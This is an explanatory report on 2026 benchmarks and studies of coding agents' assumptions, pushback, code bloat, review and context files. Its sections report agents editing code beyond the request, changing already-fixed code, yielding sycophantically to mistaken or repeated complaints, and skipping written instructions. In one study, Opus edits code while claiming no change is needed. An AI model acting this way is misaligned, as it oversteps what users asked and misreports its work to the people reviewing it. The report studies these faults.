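With only 100 tasks, the ranking of the top models is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the implementation score is 58% to 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 50% to 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also helped create the tasks and write the tests, which may have given it an advantage.

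To measure how much the conversation helped, Li and colleagues ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 of the 100 tasks when it couldn't ask the client anything, 49 when it could, and 75 when it received the full requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5, 39 and 71. Asking questions helped both models a lot, but neither asked enough of them. Luna completed 26 fewer tasks when it had to ask for information than when it had the full requirements, and it failed 25 even with the full requirements. The proportions may differ for the stronger models, which were not included in this comparison.

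All nine models could choose when to end the conversation, and all ended it early. By then, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. The agents rarely misunderstood a requirement once the client had fully explained it. They answered 3% to 6% of the questions about such requirements wrongly and another 2% to 15% incompletely.

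But understanding a requirement didn't guarantee correct code. Each model explained 6% to 8% of all the requirements correctly but implemented them wrongly. In one task, Luna correctly stated that the program should report an error if it received badly formed historical data, but that an empty history was acceptable. Its code first converted whatever it received into a list, which turned one kind of bad data into an empty history that the program accepted. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), another test in which agents build projects from vague requests, also shows that drawing out more requirements by asking doesn't guarantee a better result. GPT-5.5 drew out more of them than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored one point lower overall.

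Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash did worse when they could keep asking the client questions while writing code than when they had to finish asking first. Luna fell from 49 completed tasks to 26, and GLM-5.3 Flash from 39 to 13. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up their old assumptions with the client's newer answers. In HiL-Bench, most gaps appeared only after the agent had started exploring. This is compatible with the SWE-Clar result, because agents there could read the files before they asked and were only barred from writing code. Both results fit a routine in which the agent explores, asks, and then writes, much like working from the detailed specification that Karpathy came to prefer by April.

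SWE-Clar instructs its agents to ask the client about anything important that is unclear, as a context file might. It therefore measures how well agents ask when told to, but not whether they would ask without being told. Part of Karpathy's complaint was that his agents carried on without asking at all.

### Whether agents object

Karpathy also complained that models don't push back when they should. There is much less evidence on this. The 2026 experiments mostly test whether an agent will leave good code alone when a user wrongly asks for a change, and don't test whether it will object to a bad decision, such as putting customers' phone numbers at a public web address. HiL-Bench does include contradictory requests, but its main scores combine them with the other blockers.

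*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to leave the program's code alone and say so. The agents changed it anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and harness. Telling them to reproduce the bug first helped, but they then also left some partly fixed bugs alone.

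The same difficulty appears when a user complains about working code, as the repair shop's programmer did about the dates. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints. When rules told the agent to stand firm, one model ignored 54% to 70% of valid bug reports. Having the agent record its claims about the code before it dealt with the complaint worked better. Unnecessary edits fell to between 23% and 50%, and the model that had ignored valid reports tried to fix the bug in all 11 of them. Eleven reports is a small sample, but the comparison shows why just telling an agent to disagree more is a poor way to reduce sycophancy.

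Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested how long an agent could keep objecting. A simulated developer asked Codex or Claude Code ten times in a row to refactor an already fairly clean program (reorganise its code without changing what it does). The first round improved the programs by standard measures of quality, and later rounds added little. Across 3,000 requests to five models, the agents left the code unchanged only 454 times.

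Some of the refusals were sensible. One agent wrote, "I won't make changes just because the request is repeated." But the refusals often didn't last. On the shorter programs, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped soonest, after about three requests on average. It then gave in to later requests and changed, on average, 6.7 times as many lines as the original program contained.

On the longer programs, Opus edited the code in 72% of the replies in which it appeared to claim that no change was needed. That figure may be too high, because Jiang and colleagues found the claims by searching for key phrases, which can also match a remark that one file needs no more work. They also made the simulated developer unreasonable on purpose. Someone who asks for the same thing ten times presumably wants something changed, and a human colleague might give in too, though probably after asking what was wrong with the code.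 The agents did ask for a concrete goal in 275 of the 454 replies that left the code unchanged, but the simulated developer was not allowed to give one.

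## Whether excess code builds up and unrequested edits persist

Excess code usually does less immediate harm than a wrong assumption, because the program still works. Cherny is betting that later models will clean up what earlier ones leave behind. If so, the repair shop can live with a bloated export system for a while. Snorkel AI's *SlopCodeBench* (2026), the introduction to an interview about a benchmark the company helped to fund, takes the opposite view, warning that "the slop accumulates with each iteration until the code becomes unmanageable". On this view, each needless layer makes the next change harder, and an agent may add yet another layer to get around it.

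### Agents that extend their own code

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task and stop when it finishes, so the agent never has to extend a program it designed earlier. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps, for a total of 196 steps. The agent writes a program to meet the first specification, then extends that program to meet each new one. It starts each later step with the existing code but no record of the earlier conversation.

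In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to find exact text or simple patterns in Python files. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that assumes Python throughout its first version has a lot to rework at the second step and again at the fifth. The specifications describe what the program must do but not how to organise it, and the agent never sees the tests.

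Orlanski and colleagues compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, the newest Opus model when Karpathy wrote his notes. None solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the steps. This measure is very strict because a mistake at the second step can cause test failures at every later one. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of each step's new requirements at 28.1% of the steps, and the tests of the core requirements at 66.8%.

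Across the models, the pass rate on core requirements fell from 64.6% at the first step to 35.5% at the last. The agents' own bad code may have caused some of that fall, but the later steps may also have been harder. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have had to give some agents a well-designed program at a late step and compare the results.

### How the researchers measured excess code

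Their first measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overgrown functions. (A function is a named block of code that does a particular job.) It uses cyclomatic complexity, or CC, which counts the independent routes through a function. A function with no branches has a CC of 1, and each "if" or loop adds about one more. Orlanski and colleagues give each function a "mass" that also takes account of its length:

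mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose the repair shop's program has four small functions, each with a CC of 4 and 25 lines. Each has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20, for a total of 80. The export function has a CC of 8 and 36 lines, so its mass is 8 × 6 = 48. No function has a CC above 10, so erosion is zero.

The shop then asks for three more file formats, and the agent adds them all to the export function, which grows to 100 lines with a CC of 16. Its mass is now 16 × 10 = 160, and erosion is 160 / (160 + 80), or 0.67. If the agent had written a small function for each format, erosion would have stayed at zero. Both designs would export identical files, so tests of the export would give the same results.

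The measure changes rather abruptly at the cutoff. A function with a CC of 10 adds nothing to erosion, but if it gains one more branch, its whole mass counts.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns the researchers considered wasteful. A typical pattern is a variable that the program creates and uses only once. A line that does both counts once.

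### Growth from step to step

Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Both measures are shares of the program, so they don't rise merely because it gets longer. The average program began with 3.6 highly complex functions and ended with 23.7, though some growth in complexity is unavoidable when a program does more.

In one eight-step problem, Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard component to read the options a user types. By the last step, the function had 240 lines and its CC had risen from 13 to 92. Opus had replaced the standard component with handwritten code, with a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options, and never moved the repeated code into a shared function. The New York University researcher had described the same habit in February, when an agent kept adding rules of thumb to a design that needed replacing.

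Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, against 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. The projects with the most GitHub stars had about the same verbosity as those with the fewest.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Their standard instructions were to write a program that met the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do," whereas open-source developers usually expect to maintain their code. The researchers also designed the 137 patterns to find waste in agents' code, and a list based on human habits might have narrowed the gap. But the choice of patterns doesn't explain why verbosity grew during the runs, because nearly all of that growth came from duplication. Duplicated code increased by 96%, while the density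 of the wasteful patterns increased by only 0.3%.

Duplication isn't always a fault, either. Hugging Face's Transformers, a well-known project written by humans, has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

Human code also gets more verbose with time. Among the projects with enough history to compare, 68% ended more verbose than they began, not far below the agents' 75.5%. The speeds differed more, with verbosity rising by 0.0144 per step for the agents and 0.0022 per sampled version for the human projects. But these units don't match well, since each agent step adds a substantial feature, whereas two sampled versions of a human project may be separated by a small fix or years of work.

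### Whether excess code makes the next change harder

An appendix to the study is more directly relevant to Cherny's bet. Orlanski and colleagues calculated how strongly several measures of the code at one step correlated with the agent's pass rate and running cost at the next. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

| Measure of the code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
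|---|---|---|
| Structural erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion had almost no relationship with whether the next change would work, and this held when the cutoff was changed to 8 or 12. Program length was a better predictor, especially of cost, which makes sense because an agent has to read more code before changing a longer program. But that length includes code the program needs as well as excess code. Later steps also have different tasks as well as longer programs, so even the correlation of 0.502 doesn't prove that length caused the cost.

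The experiment provides good evidence that excess code builds up, but only weak evidence that it stops an agent from making the next change. That favours Cherny more than the benchmark's name suggests. His side could say that agents tolerate messy code better than people do. However, the programs were small and went through at most eight steps, while a business may change its software thousands of times. The study also didn't measure how hard the code was for a person to read.

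No one also asked a new agent to clean up the finished programs, which would have tested the bet directly. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the first round of refactoring improved the programs, but those were already fairly clean, and a program with 24 overgrown functions would be a harder test.

### Prompts for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tested two other prompts on three of OpenAI's models. In the "anti-slop" prompt, they told the agent to avoid faults such as very large functions, needless safeguards and trivial wrappers. In the "plan-first" prompt, they told it to plan, write a simple solution, check it, and then refactor it.

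Both prompts made the code leaner. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. Its code was then less eroded than the average human project and almost as concise. This weakens any claim that agents cannot write lean code, but the scores probably overstate the gain in quality. The prompt named several of the patterns the researchers counted, including variables used only once, so an agent could improve its score by avoiding them without improving the overall design.

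The share of steps at which GPT-5.5 passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2% with the anti-slop prompt and 8.2% with the plan-first prompt. The pass rate on core requirements changed much less, from 66.8% to 63.3% with the anti-slop prompt and 67.3% with the plan-first prompt. The researchers don't establish why fewer steps passed every test. One untested explanation is that an agent told to avoid extra checks might leave out some that the hidden tests require.

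The prompts mainly led the agents to write better initial code, and quality then declined from step to step at about the same rate as without them. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt had better code at the last step than at the first. A programmer who wants lean code after fifty changes may therefore need to keep intervening.

### Whether newer models write leaner code

The same benchmark allows a comparison between successive models that all received the standard instructions.

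| Model or group | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Human projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |

By these measures, each new OpenAI model wrote leaner code than the last, as Cherny expected, but models from Anthropic, his own company, did not. The increases for Opus are small compared with the variation between programs, so they may not mean that its code got worse. Opus 4.7 met more of the core requirements than Opus 4.5 but did not write leaner code, which shows that a more capable model does not automatically write cleaner code.

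If Karpathy was right that training gave models little reward for elegant code, OpenAI may simply have rewarded it more. But the benchmark can't show how either company trained its models.

### Why passing tests is not enough

Code can pass its tests and still be hard for the next programmer to understand, or break after a small change later. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark. The agent has to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings that ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly, as the old code had done.

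The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function so that warnings go to a file, only the first line of each warning will reach it. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, had required proper use of the function, so Opus failed the task.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how often maintainers and tests disagree. METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers which changes were written by people. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes.

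That result shows how subjective code review is, and METR adjusted for it by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Verbose code was only one of their reasons. They also objected to changes that ignored the project's conventions, broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

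Some of METR's choices made the review easier for the models. The maintainers ignored missing tests, and METR deleted stray debugging files before the maintainers saw the code, which hid some of the clutter that Karpathy complained about. But the agents couldn't revise a change after a maintainer's comments, which made the review harder than real work. METR thinks that better prompts could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is older than the models Karpathy was using in January. It improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

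### FrontierCode

Cognition used maintainers' standards to build a benchmark it could run on every new model. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as "blockers", meaning they would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise, it earns points for the criteria it meets, including style and readability.

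Ordinary tests check behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, because tests that pass there can't detect the problem the agent was supposed to fix.

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Claude Fable 5 later scored about 30%, according to Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. The new version also has more blockers, many of which concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs even when the request mentions only one place.

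Claude Opus 5.5 led Cognition's results with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Other models fell much further, including Kimi K3, which dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. Version 1.1 had therefore understated the gap between the best and weaker models on larger jobs. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on version 2.0, the best score in its comparison.

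Fable's score of 49.1% means that maintainers would accept at least that share of its changes, and probably more, because an acceptable change can still lose points for style. If the acceptable changes earned 80% of the points on average, the score would mean that about 61% of the changes were acceptable.

The other half of the points can't all be attributed to excess code, because an agent also scores zero if it misunderstands the request or leaves a bug. Cognition's standard is also stricter than ordinary practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's checks had found problems in the original. Without a score for human programmers under the same rules, nobody can say how far Fable 5.2 is from a good maintainer.

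Fable 5's higher score than Opus 4.8 on the hardest tasks still supports Cherny's general expectation, since those tasks are graded on quality as well as correctness. Cognition, which sells coding agents and has no obvious interest in criticizing them, wrote in October that models still struggle to "anticipate long-term consequences of their changes".

### Unrequested edits

FrontierCode also checks whether an agent changed more than the task required. According to Lu and colleagues, a maintainer can list the files an agent may touch, limit the number of lines it changes, or have a language model check that the edits stay within a particular function. Exceeding these limits can be a blocker. But the published results combine this check with all the others, so they don't show how often agents failed it or whether newer models fail it less.

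METR's maintainers rejected some changes because they touched unrelated code and broke something. That rejection category covers only edits that caused visible damage. If an agent renamed a few variables elsewhere in the file or deleted a comment it didn't understand, the maintainers might have missed the edit or recorded it as a code quality problem.

The needless edits that Gloaguen and colleagues recorded are a different case because a user had at least reported a problem. The support for Karpathy's complaint about deleted comments comes from Osmani's similar account, not from METR's or Cognition's figures.

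Wrongly deleted comments are hard to count automatically, because an agent is sometimes right to remove a comment. If the repair shop has replaced its card reader and the agent deletes the two-second pause from the shop's page, the comment about the old reader should go too. If the old reader is still in use, limiting which files the agent may change would not protect the comment, since the export button belongs in the same file. Checking that the agent only edits the export function would protect it, if the maintainer knew beforehand where the new code should go.

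## Whether written instructions correct the faults

Karpathy tried to correct the agents' faults with written instructions, but the faults continued despite "a few simple attempts to fix it via instructions in CLAUDE.md", as the coding blog Agentpedia quotes him. He didn't publish the instructions or say how he judged the results, so his remark can't show whether better instructions would have worked.

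### How a context file reaches the model

According to Anthropic, Claude Code gives the model the contents of CLAUDE.md as a message from the user, right after the system prompt (the standing instructions that Anthropic writes). If the programmer edits the file during a session, the agent keeps using the old text until the programmer reloads the file or starts a new session.

The model produces its next piece of text from everything in the context window, where the file may be a few dozen lines among thousands of lines of code and command output. It doesn't execute the file like a program. Anthropic calls the file "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook for any action the programmer must be able to block. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, such as before every edit. A hook could stop the repair shop's agent from deleting a comment,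 but it couldn't detect whether the agent had silently chosen between two prices.

Written rules also have difficulty correcting silent assumptions, because an agent can follow the rule "state your assumptions" only if it notices that it is making one. GPT-5.4 apparently didn't notice its assumption when it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge.

Agents also skip rules that need no judgement. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, gave Claude Code a CLAUDE.md file with the rule that every function it wrote or changed must begin with the comment "@tracked". Without the file, the agent added the comment to none of 1,669 functions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 60–68% of functions, depending on the length of the file.

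The length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the position of the rule and even a second file that contradicted the rule had no detectable effect on compliance. The task mattered much more. Claude complied in 83% of cases when it added one small function, but in 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar.

Compliance also fell during some sessions. When Claude built an analytics page, it marked 98% of the component functions it wrote at the start of the session, but only 14% of those from the sixteenth onwards. This may be because the model copies its own recent code, so one omission makes the next more likely. The decline needs a separate test, because McMillan found it only while analysing the results and some other kinds of file did not show it.

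*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents follow written instructions in real projects. The researchers had a model write small programs that check whether a saved change follows a particular instruction, and could check 2,053 instructions this way. On average, agents followed an instruction in 60% of the changes it applied to, and Claude Code did so in 52%. Agents followed 54% of the instructions every time and never followed 37% of them.

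These figures are rough. Half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and 27 of the 94 checking programs that the researchers inspected by hand were wrong. The researchers did not compare these agents with agents that lacked the instructions, so the agents may have done some of what the instructions required anyway. They could check only instructions that leave evidence in the changed files or the description of the change, and an instruction to ask when uncertain usually leaves none there.

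### Forrest Chang's rules

On 27 January 2026, the day after Karpathy's notes, Forrest Chang published a 65-line CLAUDE.md file on GitHub that turned the complaints into rules. The project, *Karpathy-Inspired Claude Code Guidelines*, is now published under the name of Multica, Chang's platform for running coding agents. It has four headings, and most of the rules match a particular complaint.

| Heading | Rules | Fault they target |
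|---|---|---|
| Think Before Coding | State assumptions and ask when uncertain; present the possible readings of an ambiguous request; stop when confused and name what is unclear | Silent assumptions, unmanaged confusion, failure to seek clarification |
| Think Before Coding | Mention a simpler approach if there is one; push back when warranted | Failure to object or present tradeoffs |
| Simplicity First | Add no features or options beyond the request, no abstractions for code used once, and no error handling for impossible situations | Overcomplicated code and APIs, bloated abstractions |
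| Simplicity First | Rewrite 200 lines that could be 50 | The 1,000 lines that Karpathy had cut to 100 |
| Surgical Changes | Leave neighbouring code, comments and formatting alone; don't refactor what works; match the existing style | Unrequested edits |
| Surgical Changes | Remove whatever your own change left unused; mention older dead code without deleting it | Leftover dead code |
| Goal-Driven Execution | Turn the task into tests, state a brief plan with a check for each step, and loop until the checks pass | None; this is Karpathy's advice on success criteria |

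The rule about neighbouring comments is specific enough to protect the note about the repair shop's card reader. The rules on disagreement are much weaker. Chang gives only one concrete reason for objecting, that a simpler approach exists, and this wouldn't help when a user wants to put customers' phone numbers at a public web address. Chang also never instructs the agent to stand firm when a user wrongly complains about working code, although Karpathy had called the models sycophantic.

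Nobody appears to have published a proper controlled test of the file, and Agentpedia found no test results in the project. By 30 October the project had 226,645 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. This shows that many programmers recognised the complaints, but users gave almost 6,000 of the stars on the first day, before anyone could have tested the file much.

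Tessl, which lists and scores instruction files for agents, reports an average score of 92% with Chang's rules, or 1.14 times the baseline, which implies about 81% without them. The comparison covers only three scenarios, and the listing doesn't explain how Tessl scored them. Agentpedia's *Karpathy CLAUDE.md Rules + 8 More* repeats a larger claim, that a 12-rule version cut Claude's mistakes from 41% to 3%. That figure means little without a definition of a mistake and a comparison on the same tasks. By October, Agentpedia was telling readers to treat such claims as unverified unless the author shows the method and data.

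### Two tests of task success

Researchers have tested ordinary context files more carefully. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), first released in February, describes a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. Four agents attempted each task without a context file, with a model-generated one, and with the developers' own. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests.

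| Agent and model | Success with no file (%) | Generated file (%) | Developers' file (%) | Cost with no file ($) | Generated file ($) | Developers' file ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

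Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and the generated files lowered it by about 2. Either difference could easily be due to chance. The average cost per task rose by 19% with the developers' files and 23% with the generated ones. On 300 tasks from better-known projects, generated files again made no significant difference to success and raised the average cost by 20%.

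The agents did follow the files, at least in their choice of tools. They used uv, a program that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which helps explain the cost. These findings are consistent with McMillan's results, because an agent can use a tool frequently and still often skip a rule.

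Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the generated context files mostly repeated the projects' existing documentation. When they deleted that documentation and reran three of the agents, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average. A context file may therefore help most in a project that has little other documentation.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent tried every task three times with no context, three times with the full AGENTS.md in its prompt, and three times with reference pages that it could open when needed. Hidden tests scored the 288 valid runs.

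Codex passed 30 of 51 runs with no context (58.8%), 29 with the full file (56.9%) and 27 with the reference pages (52.9%). Claude passed 24 of 45 runs with no context (53.3%) and 25 in each of the other conditions (55.6%). The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. According to Khatri's simulation, it would have detected a 30-percentage-point difference only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

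Khatri measured effort by time, tool calls and the amount of text produced, and these barely changed for Codex. One project's file may have saved Claude time by warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. The evidence comes from only five tasks, but the explanation is plausible because an agent can't learn how slow the tests are without running them.

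Khatri also examined four failures that nearly passed. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but wrote code that reacted only after a request had failed. Khatri concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. Four cases is a small sample, but a file of project facts would probably not have fixed the token failure.

### Why these results don't settle Karpathy's complaint

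Karpathy complained about assumptions, excess code and stray edits, but both experiments measured whether the code passed its tests. Reducing those faults doesn't always improve test results. With the SlopCodeBench prompts that asked for better code, GPT-5.5 wrote leaner programs, but they passed all their tests less often.

The mismatch is worse for silent assumptions. Many of the original task descriptions were too vague, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite them with precise specifications. This made the benchmark fairer but removed the gaps that an agent should ask about.

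A rule that made agents ask questions could lower their scores when nobody is there to answer. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 asked for clarification instead of writing any code in 38 of 150 sessions. All 38 sessions would fail hidden tests, even if the questions were good.

### Examples and prohibitions

The best wording for instructions may also depend on the model. In the July conversation with Willison, Thariq Shihipar said that models from around the time of Opus 4 worked better with many examples in the system prompt. He said the Claude Code team got better results with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 by removing the examples, because the models were more creative than the examples were. The New York University researcher's agent had also followed any example it saw too closely.

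The team also removed many prohibitions because they confused the newest models when a user later asked for something that conflicted with them. Cat Wu cited a rule that Claude should always verify changes to what the user sees. This was usually good advice, but not when someone wanted one word changed quickly. The team rewrote such rules to explain the reasons for them. The system prompt for the newest models shrank by 80%, while older models kept the full version.

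If this advice also applies to context files, Chang's rules may suit older models better. Nearly half of the rules under the first three headings begin with "No" or "Don't", and Chang last updated the project in April. But Wu said the team mainly tested whether Claude could complete a fully defined task, and was still building up its tests of behaviour. The team's success with shorter prompts therefore doesn't show that a model without Chang's prohibitions would leave other people's comments alone.

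### An experiment on the faults themselves

To test Chang's file properly, researchers would give one agent the same tasks with no context file, with Chang's file, and with a file of equal length containing only ordinary project information. The third condition would separate the effect of the rules from the effect of having any file. A fourth condition could use Chang's rules rewritten as explanations, as the Claude Code team recommends.

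Each task would contain known traps. In the repair shop, these could be the two unexplained prices, a request for one file format where the agent might add support for ten, and the odd-looking pause for the card reader. A simulated user would answer the agent's questions, as in HiL-Bench. Some tasks would have no missing information, so an agent that always asks would lose points.

The researchers would then count the gaps the agent asked about or mentioned, its unnecessary questions, and its edits outside the task. Reviewers who didn't know which file the agent had received would judge whether the code was longer than necessary. Khatri's estimate suggests the experiment would need well over 100 tasks. McMillan's results suggest some should be long, in case the agent follows the rules at first and then stops. The researchers should also record time and cost, because Chang warns that the rules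 favour caution over speed.

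## Whether human reviewers can keep up

Karpathy's advice to watch agents "like a hawk" depends on reviewers having the time to read the code and the skill to see what is wrong with it. Agents produce more code, which takes longer to review. They may also weaken reviewers' skill, because programmers who delegate the writing get less practice.

### The time available

On his best day, Cherny had 27 pull requests, which works out to just under 18 minutes for each in an eight-hour day without meetings or lunch. In that time he had to decide what he wanted, write the request, try out the result and get the code read. If half the time went to reading, that would leave about nine minutes to read each change.

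Nine minutes may be enough to review a small change. At the company described in the next part, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, so a reviewer would have to read about seven lines a minute. That seems manageable for simple code in a familiar project. For a 1,000-line change, like the ones Karpathy sent back, the reviewer would have to read more than 110 lines a minute. Claude took seven hours to write the 45,000 lines of his map of the United States, which would take 107 hours, or more than 13 working days, to read at seven lines a minute.

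Cherny's colleagues approved his changes, so he didn't have to do all the reading himself, but this only shifted the work to them. If everyone on a team produces 27 pull requests a day, each member also has an average of 27 to review.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limiting their use.

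It reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. He and his colleagues could attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the gain came to all developers at once, so better models or something else might explain it. The gain was much larger in newer repositories (44%) than in those from before 2022 (12%, which could be chance), as Osmani would have expected.

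The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating reviews.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89 | 68 |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39 | 21 |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50 | about 50 |
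| An automated review | about 19 | about 84 |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those reviewers may have read a good change carefully and others only glanced at it, but the records don't show which. Reviewers still examined AI-written code, though. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same developers and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge.

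Although review became thinner, reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it supports Cherny's view.

But a revert happens only when somebody undoes a faulty change instead of repairing it. When the repair shop's accountant discovers that the export stops at fifty jobs, the programmer will probably add the missing ones in a new pull request, which leaves the revert rate unchanged. Programmers are also unlikely to revert a bloated export system that works, or to revert a feature because the agent deleted a comment while adding it. The revert rate therefore misses most of the faults on Karpathy's list. It also misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, as He and colleagues warn.

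They also looked for repairs and found that in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The accountant's discovery came months later and would have fallen outside that period. He and colleagues also estimated how much each developer's output had changed with AI use by April 2026. Using a less strict method than the one that produced the 1.5 figure, they found that bug fixes had grown 2.6 times and pull requests overall 1.8 times. The data can't show whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for new ones that agents had introduced.

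The company was unusually keen on AI, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found the same decline in review in a study of repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed pull requests with traces of AI use less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests with traces of AI use, and 46% as many on the others, as they had in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use. Comments on the others may have fallen because some contained AI code that left no trace, or because reviewers with more to read commented less on everything.

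### More code but few more releases

If people can't keep up with the code, much of it may never reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared what happened next. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

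| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, and 0.25 is low. If both inputs have equal weight, the model for one stage is

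output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. With one unit of each input, output is 1. If agents double the code and human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.21. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26.

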